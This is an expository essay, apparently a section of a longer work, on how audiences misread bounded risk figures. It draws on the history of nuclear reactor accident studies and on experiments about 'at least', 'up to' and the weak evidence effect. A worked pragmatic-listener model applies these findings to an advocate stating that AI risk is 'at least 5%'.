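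The AEC published neither the damage estimates nor the probabilities. In June 1965 it told Congress in a two-page letter that a major accident was even less likely than before but that the consequences could be greater. Commissioner John Palfrey had argued for publication, pointing out that the AEC was calling the risk small enough to impose on big cities but too large for the industry to bear. Anyone who noticed this would have had fair reason to doubt that the worst case was as remote as officials claimed.

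Secrecy made the figures more damaging. David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a plant in California, asked Palfrey for the update, and Palfrey replied that no new report existed. Pesonen then accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the update. The AEC released the material in 1973 under threat of a lawsuit, and its officials expected the figure of 45,000 deaths to make headlines.

The officials' fear of misuse was partly premature. Walker found that opponents of three disputed plants in the early 1960s rarely mentioned WASH-740. Wellock writes that by the 1970s it had become the favorite reading of antinuclear critics, and the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called it an "albatross around our necks". Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* now presents the 45,000 deaths as the finding of "an updated 1965 issue", although the AEC never issued an update and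 Brookhaven had dropped the number from its draft.

The AEC hoped that a more realistic study would supersede WASH-740. It hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, to estimate how often accidents would happen as well as how bad they would be. He told Congress in 1973 that the old upper limits were "far from reality", and his 1974 draft found much milder consequences. But it put the chance of an accident at one in 17,000, while experts had long assumed that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million. Most of the risk came from seemingly minor events, such as small pipe breaks and human error.

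So the experts had overestimated the harm an accident would do and greatly underestimated how often one would happen. Rasmussen's calculations were also flawed, and the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, partly rejected the study in 1979. Still, the study had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. Neither WASH-740 nor its update would have helped anyone find them.

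### Worst-case deaths in the 1982 siting study

In the early 1980s the NRC was considering new rules on where companies could build reactors. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research center, studied how much the choice of site affected the harm from an accident. To compare locations without differences in plant design, Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues (1982) modeled an identical 1,120-megawatt reactor at each of 91 sites, although the real reactors ranged from 50 to 1,285 megawatts. They then applied five standard releases of radioactive material that the NRC had specified. Only the largest release caused many early deaths, which are deaths soon after a very high dose.

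According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, Congress and the *Washington Post* published figures from the CRAC-2 study on November 1, 1982. A Science News headline that year, *Markey Elects to Release Reactor Risks*, attributed the release to Congressman Edward Markey. The figures were "peak" values, the most extreme results for each site. For example, *Figures From The CRAC-2 Report*, a list from the campaign group CCNR, gives 19,000 early deaths for the Beaver Valley 1 reactor in Pennsylvania.

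Eleven days later Sandia protested to the NRC's chairman. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports* (1982), it complained that the *Post* had picked the peaks out of raw computer output. Sandia had left them out of its own report because it thought they had no practical significance. Bernero (1982), in *Transmittal of Information on Sandia National Labs' Siting Guidance Study*, an NRC memo, shows how the agency estimated the chance of a peak result at a given reactor in a given year. The core has to melt (one in 10,000), the melting has to lead to a large release (one in 10), and the release has to coincide with the worst combination of weather and population (one in 10,000):

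1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a billion.

Bernero added that even after a large release, the chance of any early deaths was only about one in ten. The median and most likely numbers of early deaths after such a release were therefore both zero. These figures exclude later deaths from cancer, but a reader who saw only "19,000" could hardly have guessed that early deaths were so unlikely.

Sandia also thought the assumed release might be at least ten times too large. Early deaths occur only above a certain dose, so a release one-tenth the size would reduce the average number of early deaths by a factor of at least a hundred.

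The financial column also caused confusion. The *Post* reported that a worst-case accident at the Indian Point 3 reactor near New York would cause about $300 billion in damage. Sandia replied that this number was an intermediate step in calculating the expected cost of accidents over the plant's remaining 34 years. The expected cost was that number multiplied by the yearly chance of such an accident, one in 100,000, or about $3 million.

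Sandia was defending its own work, and parts of the public's reaction were reasonable. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to a single reactor and is a product of estimates that nobody could test directly. The peaks were not firm upper bounds either. NIRS argued that a real accident could be worse, for instance by spreading to the pools that hold used fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists later warned in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that an accident at a US plant "could kill more people" than the Nagasaki bomb. It immediately added that probability matters as much as consequences, and argued that the industry's own probability estimates were too low. Readers can dispute that argument, but the group did not mistake a worst case for a forecast.

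In 2012 the NRC published a realistic comparison, the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA). SOARCA modeled selected severe accidents at two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, using their real equipment, local populations and evacuation plans. The modeled accidents unfolded more slowly than those in the 1982 study and released much less radioactive material, and the calculated risk of early death was essentially zero. The NRC explained that earlier studies had used cruder and often deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and that plants had since improved their equipment and procedures.

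SOARCA also reported its results as the average chance that a person living near the plant would die of cancer because of an accident, whereas the 1982 table gave total deaths. A very small individual chance can still add up to many deaths in a large population, so a reader comparing the two studies can't attribute the whole difference to SOARCA's greater realism.

### The same mistake in the opposite direction

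People who took these nuclear figures for predictions came to think that reactors were more dangerous than the analysts believed. Readers who take the AI advocate's "at least 5%" for a prediction may make the opposite mistake and think the risk is lower than the advocate believes. Overestimating the risk can lead to unnecessary equipment and to disbelief when someone checks the figures, while underestimating it can lead to too little precaution.

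In both cases, people usually believe the only number they have seen. Ontario Hydro had no realistic calculation of its pipe break to compare with the bound until 1993. Newspaper readers in 1982 saw peak deaths, while the averages appeared only in a technical report. An audience that hears only "at least 5%" also has no realistic estimate to compare it with.

Publishing a second number does not always help. WASH-740 also gave a probability, but its range spanned a factor of 10,000, and people kept repeating the figure of 3,400 deaths. Ontario's engineers could eventually make a more persuasive case because experiments showed where the old model had gone wrong. Nobody can run an experiment to show whether the true risk from AI is 5% or 30%. If an advocate adds her best estimate, her audience learns what she believes but still has to decide whether to trust her judgment.

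## What people infer from "at least" and "at most"

An audience that hears only "at least 5%" has to guess what the speaker really thinks. One rule people use to make such guesses in everyday conversation is the maxim of quantity, which the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. It requires speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) applies the maxim to a climate scientist who predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees". Her prediction literally covers any increase from 1.5 degrees upward, but Teigen argues that listeners should expect a value close to 1.5, such as 1.7, because a scientist who expected much more would have named a higher bound.

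This is reasoning from Grice's rule, and needs experiments to test it. Spelled out, the listener's quantity inference has five steps:

1. She said "at least 1.5 degrees".
2. "At least 3 degrees" would have been just as short and more informative.
3. A cooperative speaker would have said that if she could.
4. So she was not in a position to say it.
5. She knows the subject, so she must think that 3 degrees is too high.

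The last step is the weakest, because a speaker can lack the evidence for a higher bound without thinking it false. Suppose an advocate's best estimate of the risk from AI is 30%, but she can prove only that it is at least 5%. A listener who stops at step 4 correctly concludes that she can't show the risk is at least 10%, but one who goes on to step 5 wrongly concludes that she thinks it is below 10%.

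*Ignorance implicatures of modified numerals* (Cremers, Coppock and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which "at least" suggested that the speaker didn't know the exact value, and did so more reliably than "more than". But ignorance only partly excuses an advocate for giving a lower bound on AI risk. She may not know the true risk, but she knows her own opinion of it, so a listener can reasonably wonder why she gave a bound instead of stating that opinion.

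### Guessing a number from a bound

Linguists long doubted that the quantity inference worked for bounds at all. Applied mechanically, it would make "John has at least three children" imply that he has exactly three, since the speaker could have said "at least four", but people don't understand the sentence that way. Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012), in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions*, proposed that listeners consider only alternatives about as round as the number they heard. "More than 100" then suggests "not more than 150", or perhaps "not more than 200", but it doesn't suggest "not more than 101".

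They tested this online with 1,200 people. Each participant read a newspaper's statement about how many people had attended a public meeting on a highway project, and then guessed the attendance. Half gave a single number and half gave a range. About 100 people were given each combination of wording and question.

| Newspaper's wording | Median single guess | Median top of the range |
|---|---|---|
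| "more than 100" | 110 | 149 |
| "at least 100" | 101 | 125 |
| "more than 110" | 112 | 127.5 |
| "at least 110" | 110 | 125 |
| "more than 93" | 94 | 100 |
| "at least 93" | 93 | 100 |

The guesses stayed very close to the bound, especially after "at least". Of the 60 participants who gave a reason, 25 mentioned a larger number that the newspaper could have used but didn't. One made the quantity inference explicitly, writing that if more than 150 people had come, "the newspaper would say more than 150".

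Some of these results have a simpler explanation. The participants knew nothing else about the meeting, so they may have started from the only number they were given and moved up a little. This would not explain why the top of their range was lower for "more than 110" than for "more than 100". Cummins and colleagues' theory does explain it, because 110 is less round than 100 and the next comparably round number is closer.

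The evidence on roundness is mixed, however. Hesse and Benz (2020), in *Scalar bounds and expected values of comparatively modified numerals*, ran similar experiments with 1,270 Americans and found that the size of the number mattered but its roundness mattered little. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals*, report that the median guess in these experiments was about 10 above the bound for numbers up to 200, about 100 above for numbers in the thousands, and about 1,000 above for numbers in the tens of thousands.

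The two teams disagree about why people choose a particular number, but both found that people choose one near the bound. Even for "more than 20", the smallest number Hesse and Benz used, a guess 10 higher is only one and a half times the bound. A listener who hears "at least 5%" would have to multiply the bound by six to reach the advocate's 30%.

Listeners guess further from the bound when they can see another reason for the speaker's choice of number. Cummins and colleagues showed 400 people a short exchange in which a salesperson asks a customer how many CDs he owns, and he answers "more than 60" or "fewer than 60". In one version, the salesperson has just said that a storage unit holds 60 CDs. This raised the median guess for "more than 60" from 70 to 80, and the median top of the range from 80 to 100. For "fewer than 60", the median guess fell from 55 to 45. An earlier experiment with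 45 people and varied dialogues found a difference in the same direction, but for "more than" alone it was small enough to be due to chance.

An action threshold, like the storage unit, can explain why a speaker used a number that isn't close to her estimate. If an official asks whether the risk is above 1% and the advocate answers "yes, more than 1%", he has less reason to think her estimate is near 1%, because he chose the number. But if a journalist prints her answer without his question, readers won't know that. Teigen warns of a similar problem with upper bounds. A climate scientist correcting an implausibly high estimate may say "less than" without meaning that the rise is trivial, and then sound callous when the remark is quoted alone.

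The exact phrase also matters, and its effect depends on the kind of quantity. Teigen, Halberg and Fostervold (2007) measured the intervals that people infer from single bounds. According to Teigen's review, when a quantity was fixed but imprecisely known, such as the distance between two cities, people inferred narrower intervals from "minimum" and "maximum" than from "more than" and "less than". When the quantity varied, such as the price of a flight between those cities, they inferred wider intervals from "minimum" and "maximum". One likely reason is that a minimum fare is the price of the cheapest ticket, and people know that other tickets cost more.

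A listener could think of AI risk in either way. If he imagines a single unknown number, like the distance, he will probably place it close to the advocate's minimum. If she says that the risk is at least 5% in every scenario she has considered, he may instead imagine a range of numbers, like the fares, with 5% as the lowest.

### Which way a bound points

Single bounds also suggest whether a quantity is large or small. If a product costs between $100 and $150, a speaker can truthfully say it costs "at least $100" or "less than $150". Teigen points out that the first makes it sound expensive and the second affordable, even though $100 is the lower figure. Psychologists call this property *directionality*.

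Hohle and Teigen (2018, *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*) studied what people infer from such bounds in three experiments on climate-related forecasts. When a forecaster gave an event an "over X%" chance, participants mostly explained the forecast with reasons why the event might happen. With "under Y%", they more often gave reasons why it might not. They could also take "over" as a sign that the chance was rising and "under" as a sign that it was falling.

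Teigen's review describes a task in which people read about the chance that a glacier would shrink to half its present size. Those who read "over 30%" mostly gave reasons for melting, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting might slow down. A 40% chance fits both statements, but the one with the higher number led people to think of more reassuring reasons.

The choice between "at least" and "at most" can make people seem to disagree when they don't. Teigen reports that experts who give the same kind of bound seem to agree more than experts who give opposite kinds, even if their estimates are compatible. An advocate who says that the risk from AI is "more than 5%" and a skeptic who says it is "less than 20%" might both put the risk at 10%, but an audience would probably think they were on opposite sides.

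Direction can also affect what people recommend. In a 1999 study by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants advised a woman considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. Among participants given only a numerical probability, 58% recommended it.

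The migraine study used words instead of bounds, so it can't show how much "at least" would change a recommendation. But Hohle and Teigen found that such words and bounds are related. Their participants thought "possible" suited "more than" forecasts and "uncertain" was a better word for "less than" forecasts.

Lower bounds probably send a weaker signal than upper bounds. In three studies, Halberg and Teigen (2009, *Framing of imprecise quantities*) found that people generally use lower bounds more often and consider them more appropriate. Upper bounds sound like denials and reveal more about the speaker's concerns. In Teigen's example, saying that an academic has "more than 30 papers" may be praise or just a round number, but "less than 40 papers" is clearly a criticism. For the same reason, an AI company's "at most 5%" may reassure people more than an advocate's "at least 5%" alarms them.

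### The edges of a range

A speaker who gives both bounds leaves less to infer, but people still misread ranges. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), cited in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), found that some people regard all the values in a range as equally likely.

If a listener treated "at least 5%" the same way and spread his belief evenly from 5% to 100%, his average would be 52.5%, well above the advocate's own 30%. The attendance experiments suggest that people rarely do this with a single lower bound, and instead assume an upper limit close to it.

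Teigen and colleagues examined how people judge a range once they know the outcome. In their first experiment, 250 participants read two geologists' predictions of how far lava would flow from a volcano. Geologist A predicted 25 to 35 km and Geologist B predicted 5 to 55 km. Some participants also read that both geologists considered 30 km most likely. The lava then flowed 45, 55 or 65 km. Participants rated B about as correct at 55 km, the upper limit of his range, as at 45 km, but his rating fell sharply at 65 km.

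In the second experiment, the 248 participants also saw how confident each geologist was. A was 50% sure that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km, and B was 90% sure that it would extend 2 to 9 km. These forecasts don't conflict, because a forecaster can always gain confidence by widening the range. The water reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, which was always outside A's range but within B's. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), participants rated B 6.06 on average and A only 3.17, even though a forecaster who gives 50% ranges should expect to miss half the time.

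People in these experiments judged a forecast right if the outcome fell inside the range and wrong if it fell outside, and largely ignored how far the outcome was from the middle. Suppose an economist says that AI will eliminate at least 5% of jobs in a country, though her best estimate is 20%. If 5% of jobs disappear, many listeners will probably say she was right, and won't learn that she expected four times as many losses. If the figure is 4%, they will say she was wrong. Listeners can't check a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe even in this crude way.

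Other people don't notice that a range expresses uncertainty. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this the "deterministic construal error". In weather-forecast studies by Susan Joslyn and her colleagues, some people mistook the limits of an interval for point forecasts. For example, someone who sees a bar from 38 to 46°F around tomorrow's predicted high might think that 38°F is the overnight low. Readers of a chart of expert opinion on AI could similarly mistake the bottom of a bar for the most optimistic expert's prediction.

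Intervals can still help people on the whole, even if some of them misunderstand what the limits mean. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments in which intervals had advantages over single-value forecasts for people estimating temperatures.

### "Up to 47%"

The clearest evidence that people mistake a bound for a typical value comes from advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertisements, commissioned a study of a real advertisement that said Bristol Windows were "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. For *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim*, Hastak and Murphy (2012) interviewed 360 homeowners in shopping malls in five parts of the country. Each person saw one of three versions: the original claim, the same claim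 without the words "up to", or the original with a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%.

Interviewers took the advertisement away and asked what it had said about savings. Of the people who had seen the original version, 46% answered "47%" and only 26% answered "up to 47%".

| Version of the advertisement | Mean expected saving | Share answering 45–50% | Share answering 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
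| "up to 47%" | 37.1% | 40.4% | 6.2% |
| "47%" | 38.2% | 39.1% | 6.9% |
| "up to 47%", with the average stated | 36.2% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Adding "up to" to the advertiser's claim of 47% lowered the mean expectation by about one percentage point. People expected less than 47%, but they discounted the claim about as much without "up to", so they were probably distrusting the advertiser rather than responding to the bound. Stating the true average of 25% persuaded about a quarter of the people who saw it to give that answer, but barely changed the mean.

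When the FTC released the study, it said advertisers who make "up to" claims should be able to show that consumers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances. In effect, it told advertisers to expect people to read the upper bound as an ordinary result.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to other bounds. Some people may have noticed "up to" and forgotten it once the advertisement was gone, although that happens with real advertisements too. *The likelihood of upper-bound construals among numeral modifiers* also reports experiments in English and Greek indicating that a speaker can cancel the upper limit implied by "up to", but not the one set by "at most". For example, a speaker can say "up to 47%, and maybe more" without the contradiction in "at most 47%, and maybe more". A claim of "at most 47%" might therefore have lowered expectations further. The advertisement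 study also had no "at least" version.

### Plain numbers heard as lower bounds

People also make the opposite mistake and hear a bound where the speaker gave none. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, report three experiments with 2,088 people in all. In the first, 902 participants read that war threatened 1,000 displaced civilians. An intelligence analyst then said it was likely, or unlikely, that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Participants estimated the exact number:

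| Analyst's forecast | Mean estimate |
|---|---|
| Likely that half will survive | 554 survivors |
| Likely that half will die | 535 deaths |
| Unlikely that half will survive | 424 survivors |
| Unlikely that half will die | 367 deaths |

If "half" meant exactly 500, "likely" should have produced estimates of about 500, and people could have inferred from "unlikely" only that the number was higher or lower than that. The results make more sense if many participants understood "half" as "at least half". On that reading, an outcome of 500 or more is probable in the first two forecasts and improbable in the other two. In each of the first two experiments, just over two-thirds of the individual estimates fitted this reading.

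The effect was stronger when the analyst gave the probability in numbers, such as a 60–90% chance, than when he used only words, so it probably doesn't arise just because "likely to survive" sounds hopeful. Confusion doesn't seem to explain it either. Participants whose answers fitted the "at least" reading were no less coherent in their other answers than the rest, and in two of the three experiments they were slightly better with numbers, at least in some scenarios.

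The third experiment complicates the finding. Mandel and Kelly asked participants directly what "half" meant. The most common answer was "roughly half", chosen by about 40%, while only 19–26% chose "at least half", depending on the scenario. Many people may have a vaguer idea in mind, such as "about half, and more likely above than below".

An emphatic speaker can create the same impression. Teigen (2025), in *The two faces of probability*, describes research in which participants trusted a plain statement like "Jack has two cars" more than the claim that it is *certain* Jack has two cars. One explanation he offers is that "certain" suggests a minimum, so if I am certain that Jack has two cars, he might have three. Similarly, if an advocate gives 30% as her best estimate, some listeners may think her real estimate is higher, especially if she insists that she is sure of it.

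The effect is modest, though. An estimate of 554 is 11% above 500, and the median guess of 110 in the attendance experiment was similarly 10% above 100. People's numerical estimates seem to depend mostly on the number they are given and rather little on words like "at least".

### Close to the bound, but large

A lower bound therefore has two opposing effects. It pulls the listener's estimate toward the stated number, while its wording suggests that the quantity is large. The first effect was stronger when experimenters asked for a number, and half the people who read "at least 100" guessed 101 or fewer. When they asked for reasons, the second was stronger. In the glacier task, "over 30%" made people think of melting, even though "under 50%" contained the higher number. In the advertising study, the wording had hardly any effect, and people's expectations depended on the 47%.

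The same words can produce both effects. Teigen described two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". He asked one group which forecaster had the higher probability in mind, and two-thirds chose the one who said "not quite certain". He told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked who had been more right, and two-thirds chose the one who said "possible". People gave that forecaster credit for pointing in the right direction, although most thought "possible" meant a lower probability.

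When an advocate says the risk is "at least 5%", a listener could mistake 5% for her estimate and still understand that she finds the risk alarming.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a single, unprecedented catastrophe. The effect of direction probably carries over better than the pull toward the bound, because it appeared with prices, temperatures, audiences and the probabilities of climate events. The pull toward the bound is well established for counts of people and objects, but for several reasons it might be stronger or weaker for AI risk.

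When a newspaper reports that "at least 100" people attended a meeting, a reader may assume that the true number is near 100, because the newspaper could have found out the attendance and would have printed a higher bound if one were true. A listener who remembers that nobody can count the risk from AI has less reason to think that the true value is near the bound, though he may still infer something about the speaker's opinion.

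Carcassi and Szymanik, who model the listener's reasoning mathematically, argue that what people already know about a quantity also strongly influences how they read a bound. If somebody tells us that London has more than 1,000 inhabitants, we don't conclude that it has 1,100. Hesse and Benz chose subjects on which people had no strong expectations. Opinions about AI risk differ enormously, so a listener who already puts the risk at 50% is unlikely to come down to 5%. Someone who had never thought about the subject is more like a participant in the attendance experiment, and 5% may be the only figure he has.

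Listeners also take the speaker's motives into account. The homeowners expected to save about ten points less than the advertisement claimed, whether or not it said "up to". People who see an AI advocate as a salesperson may discount her figure in the same way and end up below her lower bound. A weak-sounding case for the danger can sometimes make people believe in it less (the weak evidence effect).

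Finally, people can learn from experience that they were wrong about weather and prices. Someone who mistakes the bottom of a temperature range for the forecast will find out the next day that it was warmer, and a homeowner eventually sees the heating bill. Mandel and Kelly's war scenario is closer to a one-off catastrophe, but their participants estimated how many of 1,000 people would survive, not how likely a disaster was. Someone who mistakes "at least 5%" for a best estimate of AI risk may never find out about the mistake.

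## When a deliberately modest case persuades and when it lowers belief

A listener who mistakes "at least 5%" for the advocate's best estimate may still become more worried if he used to think the risk was close to zero. But people sometimes believe a claim less after hearing a modest argument for it than if they had heard no argument. Psychologists have shown this in several experiments but disagree about why it happens, and their explanations imply different answers about which listeners are likely to become less convinced.

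### Weak evidence and faint praise

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman of Brown University named this the *weak evidence effect* in 2011. In one of their questions (Brown University, 2011), participants read that hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, then estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Those who also read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates. Yet other people who saw only the sentence about the tax credit took it as evidence that more drivers would buy such cars.

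Another question, from October 2010, was whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives in the coming election. According to NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?*, some participants first read that a Denver newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close Colorado race. They rated a Republican victory at 56.3 out of 100 on average, while people who hadn't read this rated it at 64.8.

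The effect persisted when money was at stake. Participants could take $10 for certain, or $30 if the predicted event happened. The gamble had the higher expected payoff for anyone who put the chance above one in three. Those who had read the weak evidence gambled less often. This held for both the election and a prediction that milk in a refrigerator would spoil by a certain date, where the weak evidence was a 30-minute power cut.

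Fernbach and his colleagues think people concentrate on the cause they have just read about and forget the others. People judging the election unaided might think of the economy or an unpopular president, but those who have just read about a newspaper endorsement ask whether it could swing the House and decide that it probably couldn't.

A related effect occurs in letters of reference. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gave 95 students a fictional university application from James Driver, who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, both before and after reading a reference. The weak reference said only that James was punctual and tried to look smart.

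When the remark about James's punctuality came from the mathematics teacher who had taught him throughout his course, the average rating fell by a few points from 58.4. When it came from a tutor who met him once a term, the rating didn't reliably change. A third group first read the teacher's strong praise for James's mathematical ability, which raised their average to 77.5. The remark about punctuality then raised it a little more.

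The same remark counted against James only when it came alone from someone who must have known how good he was at mathematics. One student explained that the teacher "left out lots of information about his ability". The difference between teacher and tutor was only just statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, so the experiment moderately supports the idea that the referee's knowledge matters.

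Harris and his coauthors express the inference as a condition on silence. If h is the hypothesis that James is good at mathematics and n is the teacher's silence about it, then silence counts against James whenever

P(n | h) < P(n | not h).

The condition is that a teacher is less likely to keep quiet about a good mathematician than about a poor one. The researchers asked the students for both probabilities. Of the 62 who had read only the weak reference and answered, 58 gave figures that met the condition, and none of the other four had lowered their rating. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013), by the same researchers, describes the effect as an inference from missing evidence.

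An example from NHPR helps show why this inference can be rational. One bag holds 45 caramels and 55 red candies, and another holds 55 caramels and 45 green ones. You pick a bag at random, draw a candy from it at random, and get a caramel. The chance that you picked the bag with the green candies is now 55%, so weak evidence has moved you slightly in the right direction.

Now imagine that a friend who wants to convince you that the bag is the one with green candies looks through it and shows you a caramel. A green candy would have proved her case, so you should conclude that she didn't find one and that the bag is the other one. The caramel is the same in both cases, but here your friend chose which candy to show you.

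A commenter on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about the Fernbach study, suggested that the same reasoning could explain why the tax credit lowered people's estimates. If there were strong evidence, the commenter asked, "why didn't they tell you that instead?" But according to the study's abstract, which the post reproduces, the second of its five experiments ruled this explanation out. The milk bet is also hard to explain this way, since a power cut isn't an argument that an advocate picked to win a debate.

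People may well overlook other causes in some situations and make inferences about the speaker in others. To find out whether they ever make such inferences, researchers need to know what each listener expects the speaker to do.

### A model of the speaker and the listener

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), turned the inference about the speaker into a mathematical model and tested it. The model builds up from a *literal listener*, who takes a statement u at face value. He rules out every state of the world w in which u is false and keeps his original beliefs P(w) about the rest, scaled up so that they add to 1. Writing ∝ for "is proportional to",

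L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise.

The speaker chooses among the available statements with this listener in mind. She prefers a statement that has a high value of

U = ln L₀(w | u) + β ln L₀(w* | u).

The first term is high when the statement leads the literal listener toward the truth, w. The second is high when it leads him toward w*, which is what she wants him to believe. The number β says how much she cares about persuading him compared with informing him, so β = 0 describes a speaker who only wants to inform. Her chance of making each statement is then

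S(u | w) ∝ exp(αU).

Here α measures how consistently she picks the statement with the highest U. If α is 0, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks that statement.

Finally, a *pragmatic listener* works backward from what she said:

L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w).

The listener asks how likely the speaker would have been to say u in each possible state of the world, and weights his original beliefs accordingly. If strong evidence existed, a speaker eager to persuade him would probably have used it. She is therefore more likely to offer weak evidence when no strong evidence exists, so hearing it can lower his belief in her conclusion.

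Harris's condition on silence is the same idea applied to a case with only a few possible statements. The newer model adds the prediction that weak evidence will backfire for people who expect the speaker to show her strongest evidence, but not for people who don't. A theory in which people forget other causes does not predict that difference.

### The Stick Contest

To test the prediction, Barnett and his coauthors invented a game with five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge has to decide whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides "above" and the other if the judge decides "below", and the judge knows which is which.

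The researchers recruited 804 people online, and 723 of them completed the task and passed the attention checks. Each participant first imagined being a contestant with sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which stick each contestant would show first. Of the 723, 485 (67%) expected a contestant to lead with the strongest evidence, such as the 9-inch stick for a contestant arguing "longer", and the other 238 expected something weaker.

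Participants then played the judge. They saw one stick from a contestant and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show what they believed about the average. The weakest evidence was a stick an inch from the midpoint, either a 6-inch stick from the contestant who wanted "longer" or a 4-inch stick from the one who wanted "shorter".

On a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favor the contestant, people who expected the strongest evidence averaged 34.7 in response to this weak stick, so it pushed them toward the other side. People who expected weaker evidence averaged 50.1, so the stick neither backfired nor helped.

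Suppose a judge is certain that the contestant has shown her longest stick, and it is 6 inches long. Assume that lengths are whole inches and that every length is equally likely beforehand. The average exceeds 5 inches only if the other four sticks total at least 20 inches and none is longer than 6. The chance that the average exceeds 5 inches is then about 2.7%, compared with about 54% if she had picked the stick at random.

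The observed 34.7 lies between these figures. Either most people partly made the inference, or some made it fully and others ignored it. In the fitted model, β is about 2.3, which describes a speaker who favors strong evidence but doesn't always show the strongest.

Barnett and colleagues also compared their model with one that leaves out the speaker. In this rival model, people have a minimum standard for a good argument and treat anything weaker as evidence against the claim. The two models fitted the judgments almost equally well, though theirs did modestly better once it included what each person had said about the contestants. The 15-point gap between the two groups is better evidence for their model than this comparison, because the rival model gives no reason to expect it.

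The gap doesn't prove that expectations caused it. Nobody assigned people to expect strong or weak evidence, so the groups may also have differed in attention or motivation. Everyone played the contestant before playing the judge, which may have made them think about the contestants' motives. The researchers acknowledge both problems and say they are not claiming that people reason this way spontaneously in every situation.

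### What the model implies for "at least 5%"

The following illustration applies the model to a lower bound. The numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured them for AI risk.

Suppose a listener knows that an advocate's best estimate of the risk is 5%, 20% or 50%, and considers these equally likely. The advocate may say "at least 5%", "at least 20%" or "at least 50%", as long as her estimate is at least that high. She says "at least 5%".

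A literal listener learns nothing, because all three estimates are at least 5%. He expects her estimate to be

(5% + 20% + 50%) ÷ 3 = 25%.

A pragmatic listener considers what else the speaker could have said. Suppose he thinks she wants only to inform him (β = 0) and that α = 1. Then the probability that she makes a given statement is proportional to the probability that the literal listener would assign to her true estimate after hearing it.

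1. If her estimate is 5%, only "at least 5%" is true, so she says it with probability 1.
2. If her estimate is 20%, "at least 5%" would lead the literal listener to give the truth a probability of 1/3, and "at least 20%" would raise that to 1/2. She says "at least 5%" with probability (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4.
3. If her estimate is 50%, the three statements give the truth probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1. She says "at least 5%" with probability (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 0.182.
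4. The listener weights the three estimates by these probabilities, which gives (1 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.182 × 50%) ÷ (1 + 0.4 + 0.182) ≈ 14%.

With α = 4, he expects her to choose the most informative statement more consistently, so he raises the fractions in steps 2 and 3 to the fourth power before comparing them. If he instead knows she would have said "at least 5%" whatever her estimate, for example because she always argues from the smallest risk that would justify action, he learns nothing about her estimate from her choice.

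| Her true estimate | Chance she says "at least 5%" (α = 1) | Chance (α = 4) | Chance if she always uses this bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.165 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.011 | 1 |
| **What he expects her estimate to be** | **14.0%** | **7.5%** | **25%** |

So the same true statement leaves him with an estimate between 7.5% and his original 25%, depending on why he thinks she made it. Unless he knows she always uses this bound, her warning makes him think she is less worried than he had assumed.

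He doesn't need to be certain about her reasons. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she always uses the 5% bound or that she is an informative speaker with α = 4. The first kind of speaker always says "at least 5%", while the second says it only about 39% of the time. Hearing it therefore raises the probability that she is the first kind to 72%. He then expects an estimate of about 20%, much closer to 25% than to 7.5%.

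It also makes little difference here whether he thinks she wants to inform or alarm him, because the highest true bound would best serve either aim. If he thinks she also wants him to believe the risk is 50% (β = 1, with α = 1), he expects an estimate of 11% instead of 14%. So an advocate can't prevent this inference by showing that she has no agenda.

### When the listener's own belief falls

These figures describe what the listener thinks the speaker believes. His own estimate depends on where he started and whether he accepts her argument. A skeptic who put the risk at 1% and now accepts that it is at least 5% has to raise his estimate, however suspicious he is about why she stopped at 5%. A listener who started higher and accepts the bound can lower his estimate toward 5% because she stopped there, but not below it.

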